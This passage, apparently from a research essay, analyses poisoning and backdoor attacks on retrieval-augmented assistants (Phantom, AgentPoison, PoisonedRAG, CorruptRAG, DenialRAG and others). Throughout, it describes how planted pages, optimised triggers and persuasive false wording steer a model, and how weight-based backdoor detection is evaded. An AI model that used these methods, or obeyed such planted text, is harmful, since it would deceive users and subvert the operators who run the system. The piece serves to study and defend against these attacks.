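In case D, the altered retriever R′ meets the training-based definition by itself, because it learned its response to the phrase in training. But until the corpus also holds a planted page, the phrase can't produce the attacker's answer, so the shop has no backdoor by the behavioural definition. Case B meets only the behavioural definition, so neither definition implies the other.

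### How authors use the word

Chaudhari and colleagues write that their strategy, Phantom, "mimics the effects of a backdoor poisoning attack". They are referring to the attack in *BadNets*, and they point out that a retrieval system lets the attacker get the same effect without tampering with training. "Mimics" suggests that Phantom only resembles a backdoor attack, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a new kind of backdoor poisoning and list it beside attacks on pre-training, instruction tuning and human feedback.

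The paper's title doesn't settle whether the attack is a backdoor, because the title differs between versions. The October 2024 version is titled *Phantom: General Trigger Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Language Generation*, while another version has "Backdoor" in place of "Trigger". The text of the October 2024 version still uses "backdoor poisoning" for the attack.

Chen and colleagues present AgentPoison as the first backdoor attack on agents that rely on retrieval, and they say that it needs no training, "unlike conventional backdoor attacks". They therefore treat training as a feature of conventional backdoors, not as part of the definition. In *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental*, Fang, Sui and colleagues also use the word "backdoor" for an attack on image generators that retrieve existing items before producing a picture. Certain words in the user's request determine which items the system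 retrieves, and the attacker controls the picture through those items.

Wang and colleagues' definition is ambiguous here. They say that an attacker modifies the model "through data or model manipulation", and in their list of components that attackers can alter, they count retrieved documents as data, alongside training sets. Planting a page could therefore count as modifying the model through data, but only if "the model" means the whole system, including the corpus. Much of the disagreement seems to come from people using "model" for both the model itself and the whole system.

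### Backdoors in prompt demonstrations

Researchers studying in-context learning had already used "backdoor" for attacks that change no weights. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For instance, a prompt may show six film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" and ask for the label of a seventh. The model's weights stay the same, and it keeps nothing of the task once the prompt is gone.

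An attacker who controls some of the examples can add a second pattern to them. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes two ways to do this. The attacker can insert a trigger into some of the examples or use the wording of the prompt around them as the trigger. In the first variant, every label stays correct, so a person who checks the labels will find no errors. For example, if the attacker adds an odd phrase to the negative film reviews only, the model may treat the phrase as a sign of a negative review and then mislabel a positive review that contains it. The paper presents this result as a challenge to the prevailing view that planting a backdoor requires fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples).

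*BadChain* (2024) extends the idea to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples also show the reasoning steps behind each answer. The attacker needs no access to the training data or any details of the model. The attack worked on four language models and six sets of reasoning problems, and the two defences tried against it failed.

An attacker's examples can enter a user's prompt through agent systems and shared prompt templates, two settings where users may not control the examples, according to *ICLShield* (2025). The paper suggests that such attacks work because the model learns both the real task and the attacker's pattern from the same examples. How strongly the model prefers one over the other sets an upper limit on the attack's success. The proposed defence adds clean examples to the prompt, which should shift the preference towards the real task.

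The training-based definition requires that the model learned the behaviour and that its weights store it. Attacks through demonstrations meet the first requirement, at least in the loose sense that a model learns from its prompt, but not the second. Anyone who accepts them as backdoors has therefore dropped the second requirement.

It doesn't follow that case B is a backdoor too. In a demonstration attack, the attacker's examples are in the prompt for every query, so the generator has to distinguish queries with the trigger from queries without it. It therefore has a hidden conditional behaviour for as long as the prompt lasts. In case B, the retriever makes the distinction. The generator sees the planted page only when the customer has named Norvik, and it follows the command on the page. A tester could check this by pasting the page into the prompt for a question about deliveries. If the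 command was to refuse, the generator would probably refuse that question as well.

AgentPoison lies between the two. Its planted pairs serve as worked examples, as in BadChain, but the agent retrieves them only for triggered queries. Chen and colleagues optimise AgentPoison's triggers because, they say, BadChain's don't reliably get the examples retrieved.

The precedent shows that many researchers no longer require a backdoor to change the weights. To count case B as a backdoor, one must also allow the condition to sit outside the generator, which means applying the term to the whole system.

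### Every page depends on its topic

The main objection to the behavioural definition is that it covers too much. In case A, the false warranty page affects answers about the warranty but not about deliveries. If "warranty" counts as a trigger, an ordinary false page is a backdoor. Retrieval systems are meant to return pages only for questions that match them. In the last section's example, the shop's own Norvik product page came up only when the customer named the brand, as did the planted page. If every page in a corpus has a trigger, having one doesn't distinguish a backdoor from any other page.

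One reply is that Chaudhari and colleagues call Phantom universal, meaning that it works whatever the rest of the query says. Chen and colleagues' formula includes the same requirement, since q is a random query and the attacker's output must appear once q contains the trigger.

One could test this on the shop by adding the word "warranty" to 100 ordinary customer questions and counting how many answers give the false warranty period. If someone asks how to reset their headphones and adds "warranty", the assistant may well retrieve the false page, but it will mostly still explain how to reset the headphones. Perhaps 10 of the 100 answers would mention the false period. One could then plant a page containing an instruction to refuse, and add "Norvik" to the same 100 questions instead. If the attack works as Phantom did in its tests, about 85 answers would be refusals. (Both numbers are illustrative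 guesses.) On this test, the page in case B is a backdoor and the false warranty page isn't.

The way retrievers behave also gives the test some support. The passages filled with "xbox" failed, which suggests that getting one page returned for almost every question containing a name takes deliberate work in a large corpus. In a small corpus, it may happen without any effort. If the shop has only two pages about Norvik, both will probably come up for most questions that name the brand.

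### From one question to any question

Attacks on a corpus differ a great deal in how much of the question can vary before they stop working.

| What the attacker aims at | Example | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| One question | Zou and colleagues | The chosen question, and probably close rewordings of it |
| One fact | Case A | Questions whose answer depends on the false statement |
| One name | Phantom, BadRAG | Most questions in which users mention the name |
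| One inserted string | AgentPoison | Most of the agent's usual queries, once someone has put the string in |
| No particular question | Zhong and colleagues | Many unrelated questions, with no trigger |

Chaudhari and colleagues compare the attack of Zou and colleagues to older "targeted poisoning" of image classifiers, where the attacker wants a model to get one chosen input wrong. Researchers already distinguished that from backdoors, which affect any input with the trigger, so there is good precedent for separating the first row of the table from backdoors. The attack in the last row isn't a backdoor either, but for the opposite reason. Its passages come up for many unrelated questions, and there is no trigger whose absence would keep them hidden.

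There is decent evidence that Phantom is universal, but it covers a narrower range of queries than the word suggests. The search for its retrieval string uses queries that needn't be related, which should favour strings that work whatever the rest of the query says. But the tests used real queries, and most real queries containing "xbox" are about the Xbox. When Chaudhari and colleagues raised the number of test queries from 25 to 75, success rates with Vicuna-7B stayed between 86.2% and 95.9% for three triggers. Results on two other question sets varied more. With the trigger "olympics", the retriever missed the planted passage for 16.7% of queries in the refusal test. With "basketball", the attack produced a negative opinion on only 62.7% of queries. Chaudhari and colleagues report no test in which the trigger appears in a question about something else.

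AgentPoison comes closer to the formula, since the attacker can insert the trigger anywhere in any query. But each agent handles one kind of query, so a trigger that works on any request to a driving agent is universal only among driving requests.

The reply also has two weaknesses that better experiments wouldn't remove. First, universality is a matter of degree. There is no obvious point between 10 answers and 85 at which a false page becomes a backdoor, so a definition based on universality will need an arbitrary threshold. Second, the result depends on the payload as well as the trigger. If the attacker combined the optimised Norvik string with a false warranty period instead of a command to refuse, the retriever would return the page just as often, but the false statement would matter only to customers who asked about the warranty. The same trigger would therefore pass the test with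 the command to refuse but fail it with the false warranty period.

Natural triggers make this harder still. In the *BadNets* example, a Post-it note has nothing to do with what a stop sign means, so nobody would confuse the trigger with the topic. A brand name is usually both the trigger and the topic. A seller could edit the genuine Norvik product page to add an instruction that assistants answer no questions about the product. The seller has optimised nothing and may never have heard of triggers, yet the page could pass the test. Calling that a backdoor seems odd, though a customer would find it hard to tell apart from Phantom.

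On balance, the behavioural definition is usable if it requires the trigger to work across most ordinary queries. It then covers AgentPoison clearly and Phantom reasonably well, and excludes false pages about a single fact. It should apply to the system, not to any model inside it.

### What the shop would have to do

For someone repairing the system, where the altered part is matters more than what the attack is called. The table compares the three cases that have a trigger.

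| | B: planted page | D: altered retriever and planted page | E: altered generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does deleting the document cure it? | Yes, once every copy is gone | It stops the attack, but the retriever stays altered | No, because no document is involved |
| Does it survive a new generator? | Often, at a different success rate | Usually, if the new generator believes or obeys the page | No |
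| Does it survive a new retriever? | Often not | No, or only by chance | Yes |
| Does it travel with the model file? | No, it travels with the document | The retriever's part does | Yes |
| Could inspecting the weights find it? | No | Possibly, in the retriever | Sometimes |

In case D, deleting the page protects the shop only temporarily. The retriever still maps the phrase to the same region of the vector space, so the attacker can plant another page with similar content. The shop also needs to replace the retriever.

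The answer for case B depends on which model the shop replaces. Passages that Chaudhari and colleagues optimised for one retriever mostly failed on others, although the ChatRTX demonstration was an exception. Replacing the generator hinders the attack less, because the planted text also contains a command in plain English. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by building the middle part of the passage, s_gen, for one generator and using it on another. The table gives the rate of negative opinions for the triggers "amazon", "lebron james" and "xbox", in that order.

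| Generator under attack | s_gen built for this generator | s_gen built for the other generator | Command alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 89.3%, 81.3%, 88.0% | 29.3%, 22.7%, 46.7% | 57.3%, 17.3%, 68.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 82.7%, 82.7%, 84.0% | 28.0%, 62.7%, 29.3% | 41.3%, 50.7%, 40.0% |

The attack still worked after the shop changed generators, but less well. In four of the six comparisons, the string built for the wrong generator did worse than no string, presumably because it was only noise in front of the command. An attacker who expects the shop to change generators might therefore do better with the plain command. On Llama3-8B, the attack worked equally well with either generator's string.

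A tampered model file affects everyone who installs it. In Case B, Chaudhari and colleagues point out, an attacker can host the document on a public website or edit Wikipedia, and any system that collects the page then has the document in its corpus. Systems with unrelated retrievers will probably never return it, but their owners also have no suspicious model to remove.

Inspecting the weights can't reveal anything in case B, because they haven't changed. In case E it sometimes can. Khilar developed a method that subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect model,

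ΔW = W − W_ref

and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Even harmless fine-tuning changes these scores, and the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base, and looks for the token that stands out most. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models, without running any of the suspect models. For the shop's untouched generator in case B, ΔW measured against the published file would be zero everywhere, and the assistant would still refuse to answer questions about Norvik.

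An attacker who knows about the method can avoid it. When Khilar trained models with an added penalty on the score the method uses, the method failed at every penalty strength, while attack success stayed at 1.00. The method may also work less well on larger models. Khilar's results don't extend much beyond a billion parameters, and an earlier approach that, like this one, reads only the weights got worse as models grew. Its score for telling tampered models from clean ones fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion (guessing would score 0.5).

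Cryptographers have also proved that, for certain kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will detect. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument that efficient inspection can detect the backdoor when the attacker must install it by training on poisoned examples, which is the more likely situation for a model that a shop downloads.

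Finding the trigger doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored the original value of every weight the method had examined, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Further training is also unreliable, since Chaudhari and colleagues cite evidence that backdoors from pre-training can survive later safety training. Replacing the generator with a copy from a trusted source is safer.

For case D, the shop would have to inspect the retriever. Khilar tested only models that generate text, so it's unclear how well the method would work on a retriever. Many retrievers are small, which should help, but the shop would need a trusted copy of the original retriever and several clean models fine-tuned from it. If the trusted copy works well enough, the shop can install it instead.

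## Documents that state falsehoods and documents that give instructions

The false warranty page in case A and the page in case C that instructs the assistant to recommend a certain site can only work if the retriever selects them. They then exploit different weaknesses in the generator, so a fix for one may not stop the other.

### How PoisonedRAG plants a false answer

The best-known attack that uses false statements is PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues. Each planted text must be retrieved for the chosen question and must make the generator give the chosen wrong answer when it is the only passage supplied. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that produces the wrong answer by itself will also have more influence when it appears among other passages.

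A copy of the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer, so the attacker joins two parts:

P = S ⊕ I

The passage I is about 30 words long and states the wrong answer as fact. GPT-4 writes it, and the attacker checks whether a language model gives the wrong answer when given the passage. If not, GPT-4 tries again, up to 50 times. On average, one to three attempts were enough. For the question of who runs OpenAI, for example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which Tim Cook leaves Apple to take the job.

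The purpose of S is to get the document retrieved. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the question itself as S. An attacker who has the retriever's weights can adjust S with HotFlip, the search method that Phantom also uses. The extra knowledge helped surprisingly little, and on some question sets using the question itself worked better.

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on corpora of 2.7 million texts (Natural Questions), 5.2 million (HotpotQA) and 8.8 million (MS MARCO). They took from each set 100 questions with short factual answers. The simple version's success rate was at least 88% across eight language models.

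The five texts planted for each question usually filled the whole context, and even a careful human reader would probably give the wrong answer after reading five passages that agreed on it. When the retriever returned 50 passages, about a tenth of them planted, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%.

### The comparison with prompt injection

Zou and colleagues also tried planting instructions. Each planted text instructed the model to give the wrong answer if anyone asked the chosen question. The text included the question, which made the retriever more likely to return it. The table shows the share of planted texts that the retriever returned, followed by the attack success rate with Google's PaLM 2 as the generator.

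| Question set | Question plus false statement | Instruction | False statement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96%, 97% | 73%, 62% | 48%, 69% |
| HotpotQA | 100%, 99% | 99%, 93% | 99%, 100% |
| MS MARCO | 89%, 91% | 75%, 71% | 36%, 57% |

PoisonedRAG gives two reasons for considering prompt injection the weaker method of attacking a retrieval-augmented system. Prompt injection wasn't designed to get texts past a retriever, so fewer of them reach the generator. Instructions are also easier to detect than false statements, since earlier studies had detected them reliably with few false alarms.

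The table supports the point about retrieval. On HotpotQA, where the retriever returned almost every instruction, the instructions did nearly as well as the false statements. But poor retrieval is a weakness of the particular texts they planted, since an attacker can also put the question, or an optimised string like that of Chang and colleagues, in front of an instruction. It's less clear which kind of text works better once the generator has it. On Natural Questions, the false statement alone succeeded more often than the instruction, even though the retriever returned it less often. On MS MARCO, the instruction did better, but the retriever also returned it twice as often.

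Instructions did better in newer results. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, planted one document per question and tested eight language models on the same three question sets. Their prompt injection baseline beat PoisonedRAG's false text in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and question set. With GPT-5.2 as the generator, the baseline succeeded on 94% of questions on average, and the false text on 54%. They call the baseline both "assertive" and "instruction-style" but don't print its wording, so it may not be a pure instruction. Still, whether injection is weaker seems to depend on the retriever and the model, and I don't expect the claim to hold in general.

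### Bad evidence and unauthorised commands

The false warranty page does harm because it is untrue, but the generator is working as the shop intends when it bases its answer on the retrieved pages. If the shop extends its warranty from two years to three, it adds a page saying so and expects the assistant to give the new period, even if every older page says two. An attacker's page that says five years looks much the same to the generator. A model that rejected every surprising document would be safer against case A, but it would also reject real updates, which would defeat the purpose of retrieval.

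The page in case C does harm because its author has no authority over the assistant. If the shop put the same sentence in its standing instructions, the assistant should obey it. A stranger who submits the sentence in a product review has no right to instruct the assistant, even if the recommended site is good. The attack works because the generator doesn't reliably separate the text it should obey from the text it should only read.

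A generator that never obeyed instructions in retrieved documents would ignore the command in case C but would still repeat the false warranty period. One that could detect every false statement would reject the page in case A, but it would find nothing false in a bare command to recommend a site.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *ToxicRAG*, describing the "declarative misinformation" they plant as related to prompt injection but distinct from it.

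### Measuring how well a model separates instructions from data

In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure this weakness. Their test gives a model an instruction and some data to apply it to. It then adds a probe, a short unrelated instruction, once to the instruction and once to the data. Each probe has a witness, a word that should appear in the output only if the model carried out the probe. A model that separates instructions from data perfectly carries out the probe when it is in the instruction and ignores it when it is in the data.

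Let N be the number of test items, a the number in which the witness appears when the probe is in the instruction, and b the number of those in which it also appears when the probe is in the data. Then

separation = (a − b) / a
utility = a / N

Suppose N is 1,000, a is 800 and b is 560. The separation score is 240/800 = 0.30, and utility is 0.80. Another model with a = 100 and b = 10 would have a separation score of 0.90, but its utility would be only 0.10, so it may simply be bad at following instructions. The separation score should therefore be read alongside utility. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation into a model's architecture, uses the same test and reports that it contains 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs.

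One of the test's prompts puts the data between tags and tells the model never to treat it as instructions. A retrieval system may contain no such warning, and the one that Zou and colleagues attacked didn't, so a model could do worse without one than its score suggests. But counting witness words can also make a model look worse than it is, because the witness may appear inside another word, or the model may quote the probe without following it. *SecOPD* (2026) points out both problems and therefore adds a language model as judge.

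*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares how Llama 3.1 8B represents instructions and user text at different layers, using maximum mean discrepancy, which grows as two sets of vectors become easier to tell apart. The discrepancy was about 0.61 at the input, rose to 0.91 at layer 8, and then fell steadily through layers 16, 24 and 31. The paper argues that the model starts to distinguish the two but can't maintain the distinction through to the layers that control its output. That's plausible, but the evidence comes from one small model, covers user text instead of retrieved documents, and doesn't directly show which text the model will follow.

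Newer models don't seem to be automatically better at resisting injected text. The injection baseline of Zhurekbay and colleagues succeeded on an average of 45% of questions with GPT-4o, 94% with GPT-5.2 and 55% with GPT-5.5. Some of those wrong answers may have come from the model believing the text rather than following it as an instruction, so these figures aren't separation scores.

A model could score a perfect 1.00 on separation and still repeat every false statement in the corpus, because the test contains only commands.

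### Three questions about a planted text

Three questions help tell the two kinds of text apart. The table applies them to cases A and C, and to the instruction that Zou and colleagues planted.

| Question | Case A | Case C | Instruction tied to one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text true or false? | False | Neither, since it is a command | Neither, though it contains a wrong answer |
| Does it address the reader's task or the model's conduct? | The task: how long the warranty lasts | The model's conduct | The model's conduct |
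| Would it still be harmful under another query? | Only if the answer depends on the warranty period | Yes, if the retriever returns it | No, because the command applies to one question |

Asking whether a document is true works well for simple cases, but a command can contain a false claim, and true statements can mislead by leaving something out.

The question about conduct is the most useful of the three, as long as one answers it from the text's purpose rather than its grammar. That purpose may be to supply information about the customer's question or to control how the assistant behaves. The shop's manuals are full of imperatives, such as an instruction to hold a button for ten seconds, but these tell the customer what to do with the headphones. A page might instead falsely state that the shop's assistants refer all customers to a certain site, in order to make the assistant do so.

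The question about other queries measures how far the harm reaches. It distinguishes case A from case C, but it doesn't distinguish the instruction in the last column from the false warranty page. The shop can test this as it would in case B, by pasting the page into the prompt for an unrelated question. Waiting for the retriever to return the page is less informative because it rarely does. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions they hadn't targeted, the retriever returned a planted text for only three, and no answers changed. With optimised texts, it returned one for nine questions, and four answers changed. The attack clearly does little damage to untargeted questions when the corpus is large, but twelve questions are too few to show how a false text affects an unrelated answer once the generator has read it.

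### Claims that other sources are out of date

CorruptRAG, an attack from 2025, plants one text per question. The text mentions the correct answer, says that many outdated sources still give it, and presents the wrong answer as confirmed by the latest data. One version uses a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the template as natural prose. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) cites the designers' reported success rates of 97% and 95% for the two versions on Natural Questions.

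CorruptRAG's poisoned text makes a false claim about the subject of the question. It also says that the other passages are out of date, which brings it closer to a command because it tries to change how the model weighs them. A command to ignore those passages might have the same effect, but CorruptRAG's text offers a reason that would be good if it were true. A shop's own notice of a longer warranty might also say that older pages are out of date. CorruptRAG therefore belongs with the falsehoods, and a model that never followed instructions in documents would still be vulnerable to it. To reject the claim, the model would need information about when each page appeared and who published it.

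Korn measured how much the claim about outdated sources adds to a plain falsehood. For each of 921 questions from Natural Questions, he planted either an encyclopedia-style passage stating the wrong answer or a CorruptRAG text supporting the same answer. He counted an attack as successful only if the reply gave the wrong answer and not the right one. In an ordinary retrieval system with GPT-5-mini as the generator, the plain passage succeeded on 32.8% of questions and CorruptRAG on 83.0%.

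Part of this gap of 50.2 points comes from retrieval, because the retriever returned the plain passage for only about 61.5% of questions but CorruptRAG's text for nearly all of them. To remove that advantage, Korn compared the attacks on the set of questions Q∩ for which the retriever returned both texts:

wording effect = ASR_CorruptRAG(Q∩) − ASR_plain(Q∩)
retrieval effect = total gap − wording effect

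ASR is the attack success rate. The wording accounted for 32.2 points and retrieval for the other 18.0. He attributes the wording effect to the claim about outdated sources, which is probably mostly right. However, CorruptRAG's text also begins with the question, unlike the plain passage. Zou and colleagues suspected that this prefix helps the attack during generation as well as retrieval, so the claim may account for somewhat less than 32 points.

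Lu and colleagues go further by adding an invented history. A ToxicRAG text states that people used to accept the correct answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists several institutions as now supporting the wrong one. One example, about the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, claims that newly catalogued studio contracts show Hugh Grant played Mr. Willoughby, who was actually played by Greg Wise. With one planted text per question, the attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO. ToxicRAG matched or beat the best of the other attacks in every test, by up to 11 points.

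These rates reflect the generator more than retrieval, because the planted texts had little competition. The corpora held only 115 to 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS MARCO. The four generators were also small open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Four systems facing the same falsehood

How much a false text achieves also depends on what the system does with conflicting passages. Korn repeated his experiment on four designs, all running on GPT-5-mini:

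- The ordinary system gives ten retrieved passages to the generator in one prompt.
- The agentic system lets the model search as often as it likes and read single documents more closely.
- MADAM-RAG gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies debate, and another copy writes the final answer.
- The recursive language model receives every passage from all the Wikipedia articles that a broad search finds, typically about 2,600 passages. It writes code to inspect and compare them.

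The attack columns below count only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which the planted text reached it.

| System | Correct without attack | Plain falsehood succeeds | CorruptRAG succeeds | Wording effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | +32.2 |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | +30.2 |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | −1.8 |
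| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | +8.2 |

(The wording effect includes questions that the system got wrong without an attack, so it isn't exactly the difference between the two columns before it.)

The agentic system resisted plain falsehoods well, presumably because further searches turned up passages that contradicted them. CorruptRAG's text includes an explanation for such contradictions, and it succeeded almost three times as often. When the agentic system answered a CorruptRAG question wrongly, its reply repeated at least one of the attack's typical phrases, such as "outdated" or "latest data", 63% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary system.

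The recursive system did best, but Korn's experiment can't separate two possible explanations. Using code to compare passages may help the system reason about the conflict, or the planted text may matter less as one passage among 2,600 than as one among ten. The recursive system is slow, with a median of 79.5 seconds per answer, compared with 11.0 for the agentic system and 6.4 for the ordinary one.

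MADAM-RAG is the only system on which the claim about outdated sources had no measurable effect. The debate may filter out the persuasive wording before the final answer. But this was Korn's own version of the system, and it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack, so I put little weight on the result.

None of the planted texts in this experiment contained a command, so the large differences between systems come from how each system handles evidence. We can't infer from these differences which system would do best in case C.

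### Denying what the model already knows

A generator may also have learned the correct answer in training. To counter this, a DenialRAG text, introduced by Zhurekbay and colleagues, states the wrong answer, calls the correct one a misconception and explains how the mistake supposedly arose. In their example, a season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes. The planted text gives the number as 24 and claims that older summaries counted the two-part finale as one episode.

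The text has at most 100 words, and the attacker puts the question in front of it. The table gives average success rates over the three question sets. The cheaper models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The paper's "frontier models" were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash.

| Planted text | Four cheaper models | Four frontier models | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
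| PoisonedRAG, one text | 54.7% | 42.8% | 53.7% | 40.7% |
| Injection baseline | 77.8% | 57.8% | 94.0% | 54.7% |
| CorruptRAG | 76.5% | 64.7% | 84.3% | 78.7% |
| DenialRAG | 83.5% | 53.2% | 69.3% | 39.7% |

These rates come from string matching, which could inflate them for CorruptRAG and DenialRAG. The texts used in those attacks contain both answers, and a cautious reply might repeat both. The effect may be small, because string matching gave 83% for CorruptRAG with GPT-5-mini on Natural Questions, while Korn's stricter count gave 82% under similar conditions.

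To find out which part of the text mattered, Zhurekbay and colleagues removed or changed one element at a time and tested the results on four models. Removing the denial lowered average attack success by 17.1 points. Keeping the denial but not naming the correct answer lowered it by 6.6 to 11.7 points, depending on the question set. Cutting the denial to a single sentence lowered it less, by about 3 points on two sets and 7 on the third. Naming the correct answer seems to help the attack, presumably because the denial then applies to the exact answer the model was about to give.

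DenialRAG counts as a falsehood under the three questions. It is about the number of episodes, it doesn't tell the model to do anything, and it would be harmless in reply to a question about the weather. Its weakness against the frontier models is also consistent with this. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a flat contradiction gives a stronger model a definite claim to check against what it learned in training. CorruptRAG instead presents the known answer as one that used to be right. A model can't disprove that from its training alone, because the answer could have changed after training ended. This would explain why CorruptRAG still succeeded on 79% of questions with GPT-5.5 while DenialRAG fell to 40%, although the paper doesn't test the explanation directly.

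### Slanted opinions

The question about truth is not useful when the user asks for an opinion. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write planted texts of at most 40 tokens. The training rewarded texts that retrievers rated relevant and that led another small model to give the kind of reply the attacker wanted. It also rewarded texts that still worked when the user reworded the question or the system split the text in two.

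One of their goals was to get negative answers to controversial questions, such as whether AI benefits humanity. With Qwen3-8b as the generator, the attack raised the share of negative answers from 6% to 60%. Two earlier attacks designed for the same purpose reached at most 10%. A sentiment classifier judged the answers, but a negative tone isn't quite the same as a negative opinion. For example, an answer that supports banning a dangerous product may sound very negative about the product.

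A planted opinion may contain no false sentences. It still addresses the user's question and doesn't direct the model's behavior, so it is closer to case A than to case C. The harm is that one page has far more influence on the answer than it deserves. A real customer's long, hostile but sincere review could cause the shop the same problem. For opinions, it is more useful to ask whether the text gives the reader a fair picture of the available views than whether it is true.

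Hu and colleagues also planted false facts. On questions about the Harry Potter books, their texts succeeded 88% of the time with Llama3-8b, compared with 54% for AuthChain, an attack that supports its wrong answer with invented expert sources. Rewording the questions reduced their attack's success by only 7%, while the other attacks lost a further 40% to 50%. A text that fails when the user changes a few words can affect very few other queries.

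In the printed example of what this training produced, the text states twice that the house of Slytherin has the ball, and between the two claims it states that Slytherin is the answer. That middle sentence has the grammar of a fact, but it is close to a command because it gives no information about the match and only states what the reply should contain. Nobody told the model to write this way. Such texts presumably earned higher rewards, which suggests that generators respond to text that reads like an answer as well as to evidence.

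### Demonstrations and pages that do both

Planted demonstrations, such as AgentPoison's pairs of queries and solutions, are harder to classify. A pair in which a car brakes suddenly on a clear road gives the agent an example to imitate, without stating that braking is correct or ordering the agent to brake. The example affects the agent's conduct, as the command in case C does. But the designers built the agent's memory to supply examples to imitate, so the attack also works the way a false page does, by corrupting material that the model is supposed to use. A model that ignored every command in its data would still follow the example. To prevent that, the operator would have to check whether each stored solution was good. I'd therefore group demonstrations with bad evidence, though they can do as much damage as a command.

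A single page can contain both kinds of text. Suppose a page gives the false warranty period and then tells the assistant to recommend the attacker's site, and that of 100 answers to warranty questions, 60 give the false period and 40 recommend the site. The shop can test the effect of each part by making two copies of the page, one without the false statement and one without the command. If the copy without the command still produces 60 false periods but no recommendations, the two parts work independently. If the false periods drop to 35, the command was also helping to produce the false answers, perhaps by telling the assistant to disregard the shop's other pages.

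Hu and colleagues attacked a system that split documents into chunks of 128 tokens. On a longer page, the false warranty period and the command could end up in different chunks. The retriever might then return the false period for questions about the warranty and the command for questions about something else. The shop would have to examine each chunk separately, since correcting the warranty period would leave the command in the corpus.

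## What defences show about the differences

A defence built against either false statements or instructions should also stop the other if the two differ only in wording, but should do little against it if they are different kinds of attack. The clearest test so far used a detector built to find instructions, which was also tried on false statements.

### A detector that lets false passages through

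*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes nokast-secureRAG, a small language model that sits between the retriever and the generator. It reads the user's question together with the retrieved text and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious. It needs the question because the same sentence can be harmless in one context and malicious in another. For example, an instruction to delete all previous output belongs in a manual for disk software but not in a news article.

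A large language model wrote 5,233 training and test pairs, some with hidden instructions. A second model from a different family relabelled them without seeing the first labels, and the two agreed on 95%. Rai trained the detector on pairs they agreed on and tested it on 659 others. He then tried it on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, each paired with the question it targets. These passages state wrong answers and contain no instructions.

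| Detector | Injections flagged | Harmless pairs flagged | PoisonedRAG passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for typical attack phrases | 68.8% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Small model before training | 11.6% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| The same model after training | 99.4% | 2.6% | 0.7% |

The figures of 14.3% and 0.7% are detection rates, so a lower figure is worse for the defender. The model flagged about 43 of the 300 false passages before training and 2 after it. These aren't attack success rates, because Rai didn't run a generator on the passages to see how many would produce a wrong answer. Before training, the model also flagged a similar share of the injections and some of the harmless pairs. It was probably just flagging a few texts of every kind, so the 14.3% doesn't show that it could recognise falsehoods.

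Rai thinks the detector learned to detect whether instruction-like text conflicts with what the user wants. A passage that gives the wrong number of episodes for a television season contains no instruction-like text. He suggests that training made the model focus on the typical form of an injected instruction and lose its less specific sensitivity to unusual text. He therefore sees the result as a limit of the detector's intended scope rather than a failure to generalise. That seems right, though he tested only one attack that uses false statements.

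Rai's labels show how confusing the terminology can be. His data include 500 records labelled "poisoning", but these contain instructions planted in a knowledge base. He says the model was not trained on invented facts, so a shop that chose the detector because its training covered poisoning would get almost no protection in case A.

### Would more training close the gap?

One failed test doesn't prove that two attacks differ in kind. Rai trained the detector only on English, so it might also miss instructions in Chinese, but that wouldn't make them a separate kind of attack. Adding Chinese examples to the training data would probably solve the problem.

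False statements are harder to detect than injected instructions because the retrieved text alone doesn't show that they are false. When Rai showed the detector only the retrieved text, without the question, it still flagged 98.7% of the injections. Most injected instructions are recognisable from their wording, but a false warranty page reads just like a real update. A detector trained on PoisonedRAG passages might learn to recognise GPT-4's style, but it would then also flag true pages that GPT-4 wrote. To tell false pages from true ones, it would need the shop's actual terms or reliable information about who published the page.

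Judging whether an instruction is hostile also sometimes requires context. Rai made 120 pairs of passages in which the same sentence is harmless in one and hostile in the other. The trained detector classified both passages correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 17.5% for the phrase filter. So the difference in the information needed is one of degree, but it is large.

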